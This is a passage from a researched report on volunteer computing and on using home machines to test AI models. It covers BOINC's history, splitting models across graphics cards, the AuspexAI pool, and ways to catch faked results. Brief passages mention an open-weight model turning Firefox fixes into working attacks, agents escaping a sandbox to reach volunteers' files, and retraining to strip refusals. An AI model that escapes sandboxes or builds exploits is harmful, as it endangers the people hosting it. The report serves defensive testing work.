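Scientists also had to do a lot of work to use BOINC. Under what Anderson calls the free-market model, each project had to run its own server and website, adapt its programs to different kinds of computer and find its own volunteers. SETI@home had 86 versions of two programs. Anderson hoped competition would push projects to advertise, but scientists faced a large investment with no guarantee that anyone would join, and volunteers tended to stay with projects they already knew. After the first few years, only about one new project appeared each year.

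The software also became harder to use. Anderson kept adding features that individual projects requested, but most went unused by anyone else. Folding@home considered adopting BOINC, but its technical staff decided that "life is too short to use BOINC", and Anderson concedes that they had a point.

He also suspects, with less evidence, that cloud companies and chip makers disliked a free alternative to what they sell. Scientists had a simpler reason to lose interest, since computing became much cheaper to buy. *Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures* (2024) describes how, as the balance of costs changed, attention moved to projects that need people's judgement, such as Foldit, a game in which players look for the shapes that proteins fold into.

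Folding@home had a single well-known name and worldwide headlines, and its volunteers did not have to choose among dozens of projects, yet it still lost nearly all the capacity it had gained. Better publicity and simpler organisation would probably have made BOINC larger, but they would not have made people keep paying for electricity once their reason for joining became less urgent.

### Science United and BOINC Central

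Anderson's first remedy was Science United, which he launched in 2017. Volunteers say which areas of science they like or dislike, and the system assigns their computers to suitable projects. A new project gets a share of the computing power from everyone who supports its field, so the people running it can estimate that share before they build anything. They don't have to advertise or make a public website.

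Central assignment can also use the hardware more efficiently. Suppose that biology projects have software only for NVIDIA graphics cards and physics projects only for AMD cards. One volunteer prefers biology but owns an AMD card, and another prefers physics but owns an NVIDIA card. If each supports only their preferred field, both cards sit idle. If neither objects to the other field, Science United can assign each card to the field whose software it can run, and both fields get more computing. An AI testing pool would have similar mismatches, since the volunteers who care most about a particular test will not always own a machine that can run it.

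A Science United project still needs a server and someone to maintain it. BOINC Central removes that requirement by hosting widely used scientific programs itself, so scientists can submit batches of jobs without knowing anything about BOINC. Since 2025 they have also been able to upload their own programs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A scientist prepares the container and a zip file of inputs, submits them through a web page and later downloads the results. A small testing group whose work suited this system could avoid most of the $100,000 a year that a separate project costs.

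Anderson presented both ideas to established projects at BOINC's workshops, but he found nobody interested, and some people saw a grab for power. Their reaction is understandable, because the projects already had volunteers and a shared system might send them elsewhere. Science United still supplies machines, and one of its computers ranks 159th on Arizona State University's *Top computers*, a 2026 list for a mathematics project. But Anderson reports only two real-world uses of the new container system on BOINC Central so far.

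Both remedies help scientists, but neither gives volunteers much new reason to join. They also came more than a decade after BOINC's first projects, when most of the influential groups had something to lose. A testing pool could avoid that conflict by starting with a shared coordinator and admitting testers to it before each group has built its own following.

### Who kept the software running

BOINC's volunteers gave time as well as computing power, with mixed results. They answered beginners' questions every day, translated the software and moderated the message boards. They formed teams, which competed for credit, and recruited friends and relatives to join them. Vitalii Koshura, who had a full-time job elsewhere, rewrote much of the Android version and later worked on BOINC Central.

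Volunteers were much less reliable at dull work that somebody had to finish. A new version of BOINC might crash on only one combination of processor, operating system and settings, so in 2004 Anderson set up a programme in which volunteers ran about a dozen standard checks and reported successes as well as failures. A version was ready for release only when every check had passed on every type of computer. The programme attracted a couple of hundred testers and worked well, but over time only a handful stayed active. An AI pool runs a similar risk, because people may enjoy trying to break a new model, but fewer will want to confirm that last month's test still runs on an old version of Windows.

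In 2016 Anderson formed a management committee that was supposed to make BOINC independent of him and of the University of California, Berkeley. It introduced some order, including a rule that someone must review each change to the code. But its members, though happy to join an hour-long call once a month, would not spend a few hours a week on chores such as renewing the certificate that proves the software is genuine. The committee also overruled Anderson in a dispute about how to store the text of privacy consent forms, and he took it badly. The university still owned the code, and Anderson acted on its behalf. In 2021 he effectively disbanded the committee.

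Anderson took part in the quarrel he describes, and others might tell it differently, but he gives himself only a C-minus as leader of the volunteer computing movement. He also faults how he chose the committee, because most members ran existing projects and wanted those to last, while he wanted new ones. He now thinks BOINC should have had one group to maintain the software and another to expand volunteer computing. Kevin Reed, who chaired the committee for several years, concluded that people generally have to be paid for the work to get done, and he proposed a non-profit organisation to raise the money.

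BOINC relied on paid staff for most of its history. Grants from the US National Science Foundation covered the salaries of Anderson and two programmers, Rom Walton and Charlie Fenton, who stayed for almost 15 years. The university kept about 40% of each grant as overhead. The $100,000 that each project paid excludes these expenses, so volunteer computing cost more than Anderson's comparison suggests.

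The grants were not continuous either. IBM, Einstein@Home's director Bruce Allen, and Mark McAndrew, whose company Charity Engine sells volunteers' computing time, gave money to cover gaps. After the last grant ran out, Anbince, a start-up that hoped to build a cryptocurrency and a commercial cloud service on BOINC, paid Anderson's salary for a couple of years. When its founders presented their plans at the 2019 workshop under the name "BOINC Planet", people there were furious at what looked like a takeover. The start-up never found investors. BOINC survived each gap because somebody with an interest in it happened to have money. A testing pool that has to produce results every year should not depend on such luck, so it would need several months' salaries in reserve before recruiting volunteers.

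### How much more volunteers could supply

Anderson still believes that the public could provide far more computing than it ever has. His 2018 estimate started from 2 billion home computers with a peak speed of 3 teraFLOPS each, a figure for current models that he applied to all of them. He assumed that 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that their computers are available 60% of the time:

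2 billion × 3 teraFLOPS × 5% to 10% × 60% = 180 to 360 exaFLOPS

This is roughly 1,900 to 3,900 times what BOINC had that year, before counting phones. The participation rate is the weakest part of the estimate, because it assumes that nearly every computer owner hears about the idea and seems to rest partly on what people say they will do. Anderson describes a study in which David Toth, a computer scientist, gave students different descriptions of BOINC, and about 5% said they would definitely run it. Stressing science, competition or community made little difference. In 2018, 700,000 devices actually took part, or about 0.035% of 2 billion.

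Even so, Folding@home used only a tiny fraction of the available spare capacity when it reached an exaFLOPS with about a million devices. Home graphics cards have improved since then, and Anderson expects self-driving cars, which carry powerful computers and are parked for much of the day, to add a great deal more. A testing pool would also need far less than 180 exaFLOPS. If it could retain 7,500 average machines, it would match SETI@home's computing power in 2018.

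Anderson's best argument is that volunteers can directly support scientists in poor countries and people with unconventional ideas, whom grant committees and university computing centres tend to pass over when they decide which research can go ahead. Some would-be testers of AI are in the same position, including several of the African groups that Adan and colleagues studied. For a group with no budget, slow, unpredictable free computing can still be much better than none, provided that someone else pays for the coordinator.

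## Which evaluations could volunteers' machines run?

Developers of closed models do not share their weights with strangers, who could copy the model or remove its safeguards, so volunteers' machines can directly test only open-weight models. A volunteer network's usefulness therefore depends largely on how capable those models are and how many people use them.

### How far open-weight models trail

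In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached first. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of ability. The difference in score is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking.

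The gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The larger figure may be more accurate, because models may have memorised public questions.

A lag of several months is too long for early warning of a new ability. But once an open-weight model has the ability, anyone with enough hardware can use it without an account that a company could suspend. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* featured a report in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases. The model exploited the delay between when Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix and when users receive it.

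Open-weight models also need testing because people change them. Some users compress the weights, and others retrain the model for a new purpose or to stop it refusing requests. If people use 25 retrained versions of one model, each at four levels of compression, there are 100 variants to test, and the developer has probably tested only the original. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Some open models also run where no company can observe them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

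### Splitting a model across many machines

The most capable open-weight models are too large for a home computer, but volunteers can in principle run one together. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes it to the next, and the last layer's output determines the next token. One machine can hold the first ten layers and send its output over the internet to a machine that holds the next ten, and so on. The machines only need to send each other these lists of numbers, which are much smaller than the model's weights.

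Petals, a system from 2023, let volunteers do this with BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At 16 bits each, these fill 352 GB, while a good gaming card has about 24 GB of memory. *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) credits Petals with showing the idea was feasible, but says it assigned layers by simple rules, without planning for the network as a whole, so the slowest machines and badly placed layers often limited its performance.

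Their own system, Parallax, first decides which card should hold which layers. It prefers short chains, because sending data to another machine can take longer than the computing, and it keeps each chain within one region. It also wants many complete copies of the model, so that it can serve more requests at once. It weighs these aims with a score:

score = k^α / (T + h × r)

Here k is the number of copies, T is the computing time, h is the average number of machines in a chain, and r is the delay in passing data from one machine to the next. A larger α gives more weight to extra copies relative to fast replies. Within each chain, faster cards get more layers, up to the limit of their memory. When a request arrives, Parallax finds the quickest route through all the layers at that moment, and the route can combine machines from different copies.

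Tong and colleagues compared Parallax with HexGen, an earlier system for mixed hardware, on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B. Parallax handled 1.58 times as many requests on average. In the best case, it handled 0.40 requests a second, compared with HexGen's 0.11. At 0.40 requests a second, answering 1,000 prompts would take about 42 minutes.

The paper's seven machines were all in data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them, although it calls them volunteer nodes. The experiment also provides little evidence about machines that come and go. The team timed how quickly Parallax could work out a new plan, which took less than 10 milliseconds for 256 cards. A replacement machine would also have to download its layers, and 20 GB takes about 27 minutes on a 100-megabit home connection.

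Some newer designs do not split models across machines. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a paid network that would start with models small enough to run on a single home graphics card and jobs that can wait a few seconds, including repeated evaluation calls. Most of the paper is an economic model of how to make cheating unprofitable. Lin and Zhang also sent 32 requests to BeeNet, an existing network, and all succeeded. But every request ran on hardware with the same label, so the trial doesn't show how a varied collection of home machines would perform.

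WWW.Serve, a system by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), also sends each request to a single participant and lets participants choose their own hardware, software and models. This may attract more providers, but a tester has to know exactly which model answered.

### A current model on home graphics cards

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Suppose volunteers compress it to 4 bits per parameter, and each has a gaming card with 20 GB free for weights. Passing data from one home to the next takes 50 milliseconds. Even if the computing itself took no time, the figures would be:

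2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1,400 GB

1,400 GB ÷ 20 GB per card = 70 cards

70 × 0.05 seconds = 3.5 seconds per token

1 million tokens × 3.5 seconds ≈ 40 days

The model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so adding volunteers does not shorten the 40 days. Using machines that are closer together would shorten them. With the 10-millisecond delays in Tong and colleagues' test, the same million tokens would take about eight days. Speculative decoding could also save time by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one pass. If each pass produced four tokens, the 40 days would fall to 10.

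All 70 machines also have to be on at once. If each is available 60% of the time, as Anderson estimated for desktop computers, the chance that all of them are on is 0.6^70, or about 3 in 10 million billion. The solution is to give each set of layers to several volunteers. If c volunteers hold each set, the chance that every set is available is (1 − 0.4^c)^70.

| Copies of each part | Volunteers needed | Chance that the whole model is available |
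|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Practically zero |
| 4 | 280 | 16% |
| 6 | 420 | 75% |
| 8 | 560 | 96% |
| 9 | 630 | 98% |

These figures assume that machines go offline independently. Lin and Zhang point out that real failures are correlated, and many home computers in one time zone will be off at the same hours, so a real network would need more copies.

Even with enough copies, machines will drop out while the model is working. If each stays on for ten hours at a time, a chain of 70 loses a machine about every nine minutes, or roughly 6,800 times in 40 days. Each machine stores intermediate results for the text so far to avoid reprocessing it for every new token. When a machine drops out, those results are lost and its replacement has to rebuild them.

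Renting makes more sense for a model of this size. Three servers, each with eight H100s, have 1,920 GB of memory in total, enough for the compressed weights and the working data. At the $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier, they cost $60 an hour. Recruiting 630 volunteers to avoid that bill would be hard to justify unless the pool needed the model nearly all the time.

### Many short prompts or one long run

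A split model is less impractical when it can work on many prompts at once. The first machine can start on another prompt as soon as it has done its part of one and passed on the result. Suppose a tester wants 500-token answers to 1,000 prompts. At 3.5 seconds a token, one answer takes about 29 minutes, and all 1,000 in sequence would take 20 days. If the network could handle 100 prompts at once, it would finish in about five hours. The cards' speed, their connections and the memory they need for intermediate results limit how many prompts the network can handle together.

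Long agent runs can't be split up this way, because the agent needs to see the result of each command before choosing the next. Short runs are still possible. The average rollout in Kapoor and colleagues' study involved about 115,000 tokens, most of which an agent typically reads rather than writes. If the agent writes 10,000 of them, the writing takes just under ten hours, and other rollouts can run at the same time. An agent that writes a million tokens needs the full 40 days.

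Models read faster than they write because they can process many input tokens in one pass, but home connections slow reading too. In large models, each machine in the chain commonly sends the next one several thousand numbers per token. With 7,000 numbers at 16 bits each, a 100,000-token prompt means sending 1.4 GB at every step. At a home upload speed of 20 megabits a second, each transfer takes more than nine minutes. Machines can overlap their transfers by sending the prompt in pieces, but the agent still waits at least nine minutes to read a document of that length. A tester who wants to reproduce UK AISI's 50-million-token hacking attempts should use a data centre.

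### What fits on one home machine

In *Using BOINC for AI*, a page on BOINC's wiki, Anderson (2025) reaches similar conclusions about home computers in general. They are available only some of the time, differ widely in hardware and software, and have slow connections, and firewalls usually block other machines from contacting them. Anderson thinks live chat would be worth running on them only if there were enough requests to keep thousands of computers busy. Bulk jobs, such as checking a database of hundreds of millions of molecules for possible drugs, don't need instant replies. BOINC can now coordinate many computers at once, but Anderson says AI applications need more research and development.

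Testing small and compressed models is the most obvious bulk job for a pool of volunteers' machines. A graphics card with 20 GB of free memory can hold about 10 billion parameters at 16 bits or 40 billion at 4 bits. Qwen3-32B, which Tong and colleagues spread over several machines, would fit on one such card at 4 bits. Compression can change how a model behaves, so the results would apply to the compressed copy, not the original. The compressed copy is the right one to test if most people use the model in that form.

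A pool could use this capacity to survey altered models. Giving 10,000 prompts to each of 1,000 variants, with 500-token answers, would produce 5 billion tokens. Lin and Zhang's calculations include a home card that generates 400 tokens a second by handling several requests together. At that speed, the survey would take 3,470 card-hours, or about three and a half nights if 100 volunteers ran their machines for ten hours a night. With 350-watt cards and electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the volunteers would pay about $180 in total.

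Renting would not cost much either. If an H100 generated four times as many tokens a second, the same survey would cost about $2,200. A pool that spent $100,000 a year on its own coordinator would have to run more than 45 such surveys a year to save money by using volunteers. The pool would do better to start on a shared service such as BOINC Central. BOINC can run containers only on computers that have Docker, so the pool would also have to persuade some volunteers to install it.

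Grading is probably the best use of home machines in tests of closed models. The pool pays for the answers once, stores them and sends copies to volunteers, whose machines run a small grading model. If a home card can read 2,000 tokens a second, it would need about 350 hours to read the 2.5 billion tokens from Kapoor and colleagues' rollouts, and 50 cards would need about seven hours. Sharing the grading this way could help the pool avoid a backlog of unexamined results like SETI@home's. But small models are more reliable at spotting a plain refusal than at judging a long piece of technical advice, so people should grade a few hundred answers first and check how often the model's grades match theirs.

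Volunteers' machines can also write test prompts. A model could reword 500 requests in 20 ways each, or translate them into 20 languages, to produce 10,000 prompts that check whether safeguards depend on wording. A speaker of each language still has to check a sample of the translations, since the model being tested may answer a mistranslated request only because it is no longer harmful.

Hosting test environments requires even less computing power. A few dozen milliseconds of extra delay hardly matters when the agent takes several seconds to choose each command. The main problem is that a volunteer may shut down the computer partway through a rollout, and the pool then loses the rollout and the money already spent on the model's replies. Renting a virtual machine costs little compared with that loss, so home hosting makes sense mainly for short tasks.

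Volunteers have already helped with research on small models through MLC@Home, which used BOINC to study how neural networks work. The project closed in October 2022 after completing its initial goals, when nobody wanted to continue it.

### AuspexAI's first months

AuspexAI had not begun coding its coordinator in April 2026 but was in a closed beta by mid-June. It said that the coordinator was live and that the first research group's experiments were running on volunteers' machines, but did not say how many machines took part. The software was still changing quickly. PyPI's *recent updates for auspexai-tenant* (2026) lists 12 releases of the researchers' package between June 12 and June 14.

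To run an experiment on AuspexAI, a researcher describes it in a file, signs the file with a cryptographic key and uploads it. One of AuspexAI's maintainers must approve the experiment before the coordinator sends out any work. Volunteers choose which models to host, and their machines run the work units and sign the results. The coordinator compares results from several machines, signs the set it accepts and records it in a public log, so later changes are detectable.

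Volunteers can join anonymously at the lowest of five trust levels and move up one level by linking a GitHub account. The level determines which work a machine may do and how much its result counts when machines disagree (AuspexAI, 2026). A GitHub account is weak proof of identity because anyone can open one for free, but it makes enrolling many fake volunteers slightly harder.

AuspexAI also sets every model's temperature to 0, so the model always outputs the most probable token. This makes answers from different machines easier to compare, but it limits what testers can find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time at its normal settings. In 300 attempts, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At temperature 0, all 300 answers would be nearly identical, so the tester would have to vary the wording of the prompt. Even then, the results would not measure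 how often ordinary users get the dangerous answer.

In the first planned experiment, D6, several models interact for a week while researchers watch for gradual changes in their behaviour, including changes towards harmful behaviour. The project responsible for it, AuspexAI's *Vigiles* (2026), had not started in late May. A continuous week-long experiment is difficult to run on machines whose owners turn them off. AuspexAI's software can divide an experiment into rounds and resume after an interruption, which should help if the models' conversation can move from one machine to another between rounds.

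### Risks to volunteers

Volunteers let strangers' code run on their computers, so they depend heavily on the sandbox to protect them. AuspexAI described its first sandbox's policy as permissive. The sandbox made the computer's whole file system visible to the program inside and passed on the user's environment variables, where some people keep passwords. The program only repeated its input then, and separate settings made the volunteer's home folder read-only. But a program that can read private files and reach the internet can send them to someone else, even if it can't change them. In late May, AuspexAI added a security profile that uses Linux's own controls to confine the software.

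A smaller project, Latent Fields' *Contribute Compute to REE*, invites volunteers to train small neural networks for AI safety research inside a container. It publishes every experiment script so volunteers can read the code before running it, and they can inspect each result before it leaves their machine.

Published scripts give much less protection when the test involves an AI agent, because the agent writes its commands during the run. If it escapes the sandbox, it may reach the volunteer's files or other devices on the home network. If it attacks someone else's computer, the traffic will come from the volunteer's internet connection, and the volunteer may get the complaint. Home machines should run only agents that have no internet access and no reason to attack anything. A pool should run hacking tests on rented, isolated servers and have someone watch them.

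Tests that produce only text carry risks too, because a volunteer's machine may store instructions for violence, abusive messages or working malware. Some outputs of image models are illegal to possess in many countries, even for research. AuspexAI designed its software to decline any work marked as sensitive unless the volunteer explicitly accepts it. But in the version available in mid-June, the coordinator did not yet send those marks, so the safeguard could not work.

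Secrecy is also hard to maintain. *Vigiles* plans to publish redacted excerpts and keep raw transcripts private by default, but Lin and Zhang note that the owner of an ordinary home machine can read the prompts it receives. The owner can also read the answers it produces, so anyone who joined anonymously could collect harmful material or leak a private benchmark. Hardware that hides data from a machine's owner may eventually solve this, and Lin and Zhang would offer confidential jobs only once it matures. Until then, a pool should give volunteers only material it would be willing to publish.

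## How did volunteer computing projects catch false results?

Volunteers who can read the work on their own machines can also change the results they send back. Some SETI@home volunteers cheated, even though all they could gain was a higher place in a public ranking.

### Cheating for credit

SETI@home ended up processing every piece of data several times and comparing the results, because false results looked like honest ones and the project had to check both. Volunteers seem to have tampered with fewer than 1% of its work units. *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (Biersdorfer, 2001) reports Anderson's estimate that all this checking still took half of the project's resources in some months.

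*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes two altered versions of the SETI@home program. One did no computation and returned made-up results. The other was an "optimized" version whose results looked normal, but the official program could not reproduce them. Its programmer may have meant no harm, but the scientists could not rely on its output either. Anderson told Biersdorfer that closing a cheat's account was fairly easy, but the cheat could then open another.

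PrimeGrid, a BOINC project that looks for very large prime numbers, had a similar problem in 2013. In *The PrimeGrid Cheating Scandal*, a discussion on another project's forum, RaymondFO quotes PrimeGrid's announcement that a small group had been faking results. PrimeGrid changed its checking software and removed the false credits from the cheats and their teams, some of which lost more than a billion points. The group had faked sieving, a preliminary search for factors that rules out candidates before the slower test for primality. A second test would expose a false claim to have found a prime, but a false report that a search found nothing contains no result to check in this way.

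Another volunteer noticed that eight of the accounts had also joined World Community Grid, a large BOINC project for medical and environmental research, within two days of each other. A technician there reviewed their work and found that all of it was invalid, inconclusive or still waiting for a check. The project's checks had protected the science better than the credit ranking, since the accounts already showed more than a million credits each. The project responded by tightening its daily job limits and its rules on credit for invalid results.

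Money makes cheating more attractive. In *Demonetization of BOINC credit for PrimeGrid Project*, a PrimeGrid administrator argues against schemes that turn credit into real money, because people cheated even when credit was worthless. One missed prime could add years to a search. One such scheme is Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for BOINC work. In *Credits and Gridcoin* (2020), a small chemistry project complains that it had to suspend an account for credit cheating when it was already short of time for science. The operators of a testing pool that rewarded its volunteers, even with free use of an AI model, should expect cheating too.

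### Errors from honest machines

Most false results probably come from faulty machines, not from cheats. For *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (2006), Kondo, Araujo and colleagues ran a simple program that repeatedly measured available processor time on about 4,400 volunteers' computers for three months. They checked whether each output file had the right format and possible values. They based their error rates on about 600 machines that had each supplied more than a week of processor time.

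About 35% of these machines returned at least one bad file, but only 0.22% of results were bad on average. The worst machine got 9.8% of its results wrong. The worst tenth of the machines that made errors produced 70% of the errors. Banning that tenth would have removed less than 5% of the project's valid output, while banning every machine that ever made an error would have removed about 40%.

The team could not tell faults from cheating. A wrong answer that looked plausible would also have passed their checks, so the true error rate may have been higher. Overheating is one likely cause of faults, especially in processors whose owners run them faster than the manufacturer intended.

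An error rate of 0.2% has little effect on an average, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, but it can seriously distort a search for rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts and machines return a false result twice in 1,000, the errors could outnumber the real cases.

### Running the same work twice

BOINC's standard defence is replication. The coordinator sends each work unit to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their outputs match. If they don't, it sends out a third copy and keeps sending more until enough results match (a quorum) or it reaches a limit on the number of copies.

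Suppose each machine is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and any two wrong results happen to match. A false result wins when at least two of three copies are wrong:

chance of accepting a false result = 3e² − 2e³

With e = 0.002, this is about 12 in a million, compared with 2,000 in a million without replication. The chance that 1,000 results are all correct rises from 14% to 99%. The improvement should be larger for accidental faults, because two broken machines rarely produce the same wrong number. Kondo and colleagues found no sign that errors on different machines tended to coincide.

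Two correct results can also differ, because processors and mathematical software round numbers slightly differently. One machine may return 3.14159 and another 3.14160. BOINC therefore lets each project write its own validator, a program that decides whether two results are close enough to count as the same. The validator's tolerance has to allow for rounding differences but still reject mistakes.

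Comparing results from different computers fails for many physical simulations, where a tiny difference in rounding grows at every step until two correct runs give very different results. BOINC's remedy, homogeneous redundancy, sorts computers into classes that produce identical results for a given program and compares results only within a class. One version sorts by operating system and processor manufacturer, and a stricter version also uses the processor model. Once the first copy of a work unit has gone to a Windows computer with an Intel processor, for example, the other copies go only to computers of that class. A related option keeps every copy on the same version of the program, since the versions for ordinary processors and graphics cards may give valid results that can't be compared.

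Homogeneous redundancy needs no additional copies, but each volunteer must be paired with a similar machine, which is harder to find. There is usually a match in a network of 100,000 computers, while a pool of 100 graphics cards may have only one of a particular model. Similar machines may also share a bug and return the same wrong answer.

Some results can be checked without repeating the job on a second machine. Anderson gives the example of a physical simulation, where the coordinator can check that the total energy stayed constant, as the laws of physics require. Where no such test exists, running each job on two or more machines at least halves the network's useful capacity.

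### Checking proven machines less often

BOINC can recover most of that lost capacity through adaptive replication. It counts how many results in a row from each machine have matched another machine's. Once the count passes a threshold, BOINC sends out second copies of only some of that machine's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. It keeps a separate count for each version of a program, because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but not on its graphics card.

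According to Anderson, checking results this way takes very little extra computing, rather than doubling the total, because the vast majority of machines are consistently correct. If the coordinator duplicates one job in 20, for instance, it needs 5% more computing.

However, a good record doesn't guarantee that a machine will stay reliable. In Kondo and colleagues' data, machines often went for long periods without errors and then made several. About half of the machines that made errors in one week made none in the next. One machine's error rate changed by 6.6 percentage points between two four-day periods.

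A cheat can exploit this deliberately by doing honest work until the checks become rare. If the coordinator still duplicates one job in 20, a cheat who then falsifies every result will get an average of 19 accepted before the first check. The coordinator can limit the damage by never stopping the checks entirely and by recording which results were never confirmed. If a trusted machine then fails a check, the coordinator can rerun its unconfirmed results on other machines. This works less well against someone who falsifies only a few carefully chosen results, because those results may never be checked.

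### Planting work with known answers

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposed another way to catch people who claim credit for work they have not done. The coordinator hides ringers, items whose answers it already knows, among the real work. Suppose a computer is assigned to try a million possible keys and report any that open one of several locks. Before sending the task, the coordinator picks a few of those keys at random and adds the locks they open. A computer that tries every key will report these too, while one that skips part of the list will probably miss some. The coordinator should vary the number of ringers, because a cheat who knew it could stop after finding them all.

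A coordinator can also plant whole work units with known answers, which researchers call spot-checking. In both cases, if a cheat fakes a share f of the work and cannot tell ringers from real items, the chance of passing n ringers is:

chance of escaping = (1 − f)^n

Someone who fakes 10% of the work passes 30 ringers with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the coordinator catches them 96% of the time. If they fake 1%, the coordinator catches them only 26% of the time with 30 ringers, and needs about 300 ringers to reach 95%.

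Ringers add little work. If they make up 10% of all work units, the network has to process 1.11 units for every useful one, and the coordinator has the work of finding the ringers' answers in advance. Ringers are also good at finding the worst machines. In Kondo and colleagues' study, the worst tenth of the machines that made errors got about 3.35% of their results wrong in a typical four-day period. If one in ten work units is a ringer, such a machine fails its first check after about 300 units on average. The other nine-tenths of the error-making machines were wrong about 0.1% of the time, so they would last about 10,000 units, or 27 years at one unit a day.

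Anderson told Biersdorfer that the Stanford method could show that a computer had done all its work, but not that the answer it returned was correct. This is a serious weakness for safety testing. A volunteer who fakes results at random to save work will soon get a ringer wrong and be caught. But a volunteer who wants to protect an AI company's reputation could run every test and change only the one alarming answer in 1,000. Thirty ringers would catch that person about 3% of the time, and might never do so if none of the ringers had an alarming answer. The coordinator would need ringers with both reassuring and alarming answers, and would still need to have any important test run a second time.

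Sarmenta (2001), in the MIT doctoral thesis *Volunteer Computing*, combined ringers with replication. Each machine has a credibility, an estimate of how likely its results are to be correct, based partly on the spot-checks it has passed. The coordinator requests copies of a work unit until the combined credibility of the matching results is high enough, so a result from a well-tested machine may need no second copy, while one from a new machine may need several. In simulations, this produced error rates several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary voting for the same slowdown. But it relies on machines behaving as they have before, so, like adaptive replication, it can miss sudden faults and cheats who build a good record first.

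### Colluders and false identities

Replication is reliable only if the two computers that process a unit are unrelated. If colluders control a share p of the machines and the coordinator assigns work at random, the probability that both copies of a unit go to colluders is about p². They can then return the same false answer, which the coordinator accepts. With 1% of the machines, colluders would control both copies of about one unit in 10,000.

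In a project with N work units, colluders who control a fraction p of the machines can expect to receive both copies of about N × p² units. That number reaches one when p = 1/√N, so for a million work units they need only 0.1% of the machines. Szajda, Lawson and Owen use this calculation in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations* to show how few machines an attacker needs. One determined volunteer could also pose as a whole group by registering hundreds of user names. SETI@home sometimes gained more than 5,000 new names in a day.

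Small pools are even easier to attack. Suppose a pool has 100 accounts, two of which secretly belong to the same person. The chance that both copies of a prompt go to those two accounts is 2/100 × 1/99, or about 1 in 5,000. In a survey of 10,000 prompts, that person can expect to control about two results. Requiring three matching copies would prevent this, but it would increase the computing by half, and someone with three accounts could still control a result.

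The coordinator could also wait for the first result before sending out the second copy, so that nobody holds both at once. Szajda and colleagues point out that this doubles the time and does not prevent collusion. A cheater can remember the false answer, recognise the work unit when it reaches another account, and send the same answer again.

Golle and Stubblebine, in *Distributed Computing with Payout*, suggested varying the number of copies of each task so that cheats never know whether someone else has the same task. To catch a false answer half the time, the coordinator sends out about 71% of tasks once, 21% twice, 6% three times and the rest more often. This averages 1.41 copies per task. Half of all copies belong to tasks with at least one other copy, so a cheat who holds one copy and returns a false answer has a 50% chance of being contradicted. The chance of escaping ten times in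 a row is about 1 in 1,000. Even a cheat who holds two copies of a task can't be sure that there isn't a third.

To detect cheating with probability a, the scheme needs an average of 1/√(1 − a) copies per task. At a = 0.75 this is 2, the same as sending every task out twice. Szajda and colleagues noticed that some of this effort is wasted. Cheats are more likely to be caught when they hold several copies of a task, so a sensible cheat will falsify only tasks of which they hold a single copy. Their Balanced distribution makes the risk the same however many copies the cheat holds. It needs −ln(1 − a)/a copies per task, or 1.39 for a 50% chance of detection. The reduction in copies grows with the level of protection. A 90% chance of detection takes 2.56 copies per task, compared with 3.16 under the earlier scheme.

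The coordinator has to verify a few tasks itself, because colluders who hold every copy of the most-repeated tasks could otherwise return false results undetected. The chance of detection also falls as colluders control more of the network. Under Golle and Stubblebine's scheme, the chance of catching colluders who cheat on a task when they hold only one copy of it falls from 50% to about 46% if they hold a tenth of all assignments.

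Both schemes are better at deterring cheats than at correcting results. At the 50% setting, about 70% of tasks have only one copy, so an honest machine's error in any of them goes unnoticed. A cheat with many accounts may also not care about losing one. SETI@home could not know its millions of users personally, but a pool that needs only a few hundred good graphics cards could recruit people through universities and professional groups and confirm who they are. That would probably protect the pool better than any scheme for assigning tasks, though it would exclude volunteers who want to stay anonymous.

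### Answers that are easy to guess

Two cheats can agree without contacting each other if the task has an obvious answer. If 99.9% of telescope recordings contain no signal, for example, a cheat who always reports "nothing found" will match an honest partner 99.9% of the time. Tests of AI models often have the same weakness. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request, a volunteer can report "refused" each time without running the model.

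Anderson's solution is to have the program return extra output that depends on its intermediate calculations. Belenkiy and colleagues developed this idea using a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a larger set of data. A small change in the data produces a completely different string. The volunteer's program computes a hash of all its intermediate steps and returns it with the final answer. A cheater can guess "nothing found" but has practically no chance of guessing the hash.

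They also calculated how much this would save in a system of rewards and fines. Suppose the coordinator checks a share c of results and wants dishonest shortcuts to be unprofitable unless they are correct with probability of at least g. The fine, as a multiple of the reward for a correct job, must be at least:

fine ÷ reward = (1 − p) / p, where p = c × (1 − g)

If the coordinator checks 10% of results and a simple guess is right 99% of the time, the chance p of catching someone who guesses is 0.001, so the fine must be 999 times the reward. Few people would join on those terms. With the hash, guessing no longer works, and a fine of ten times the reward is enough.

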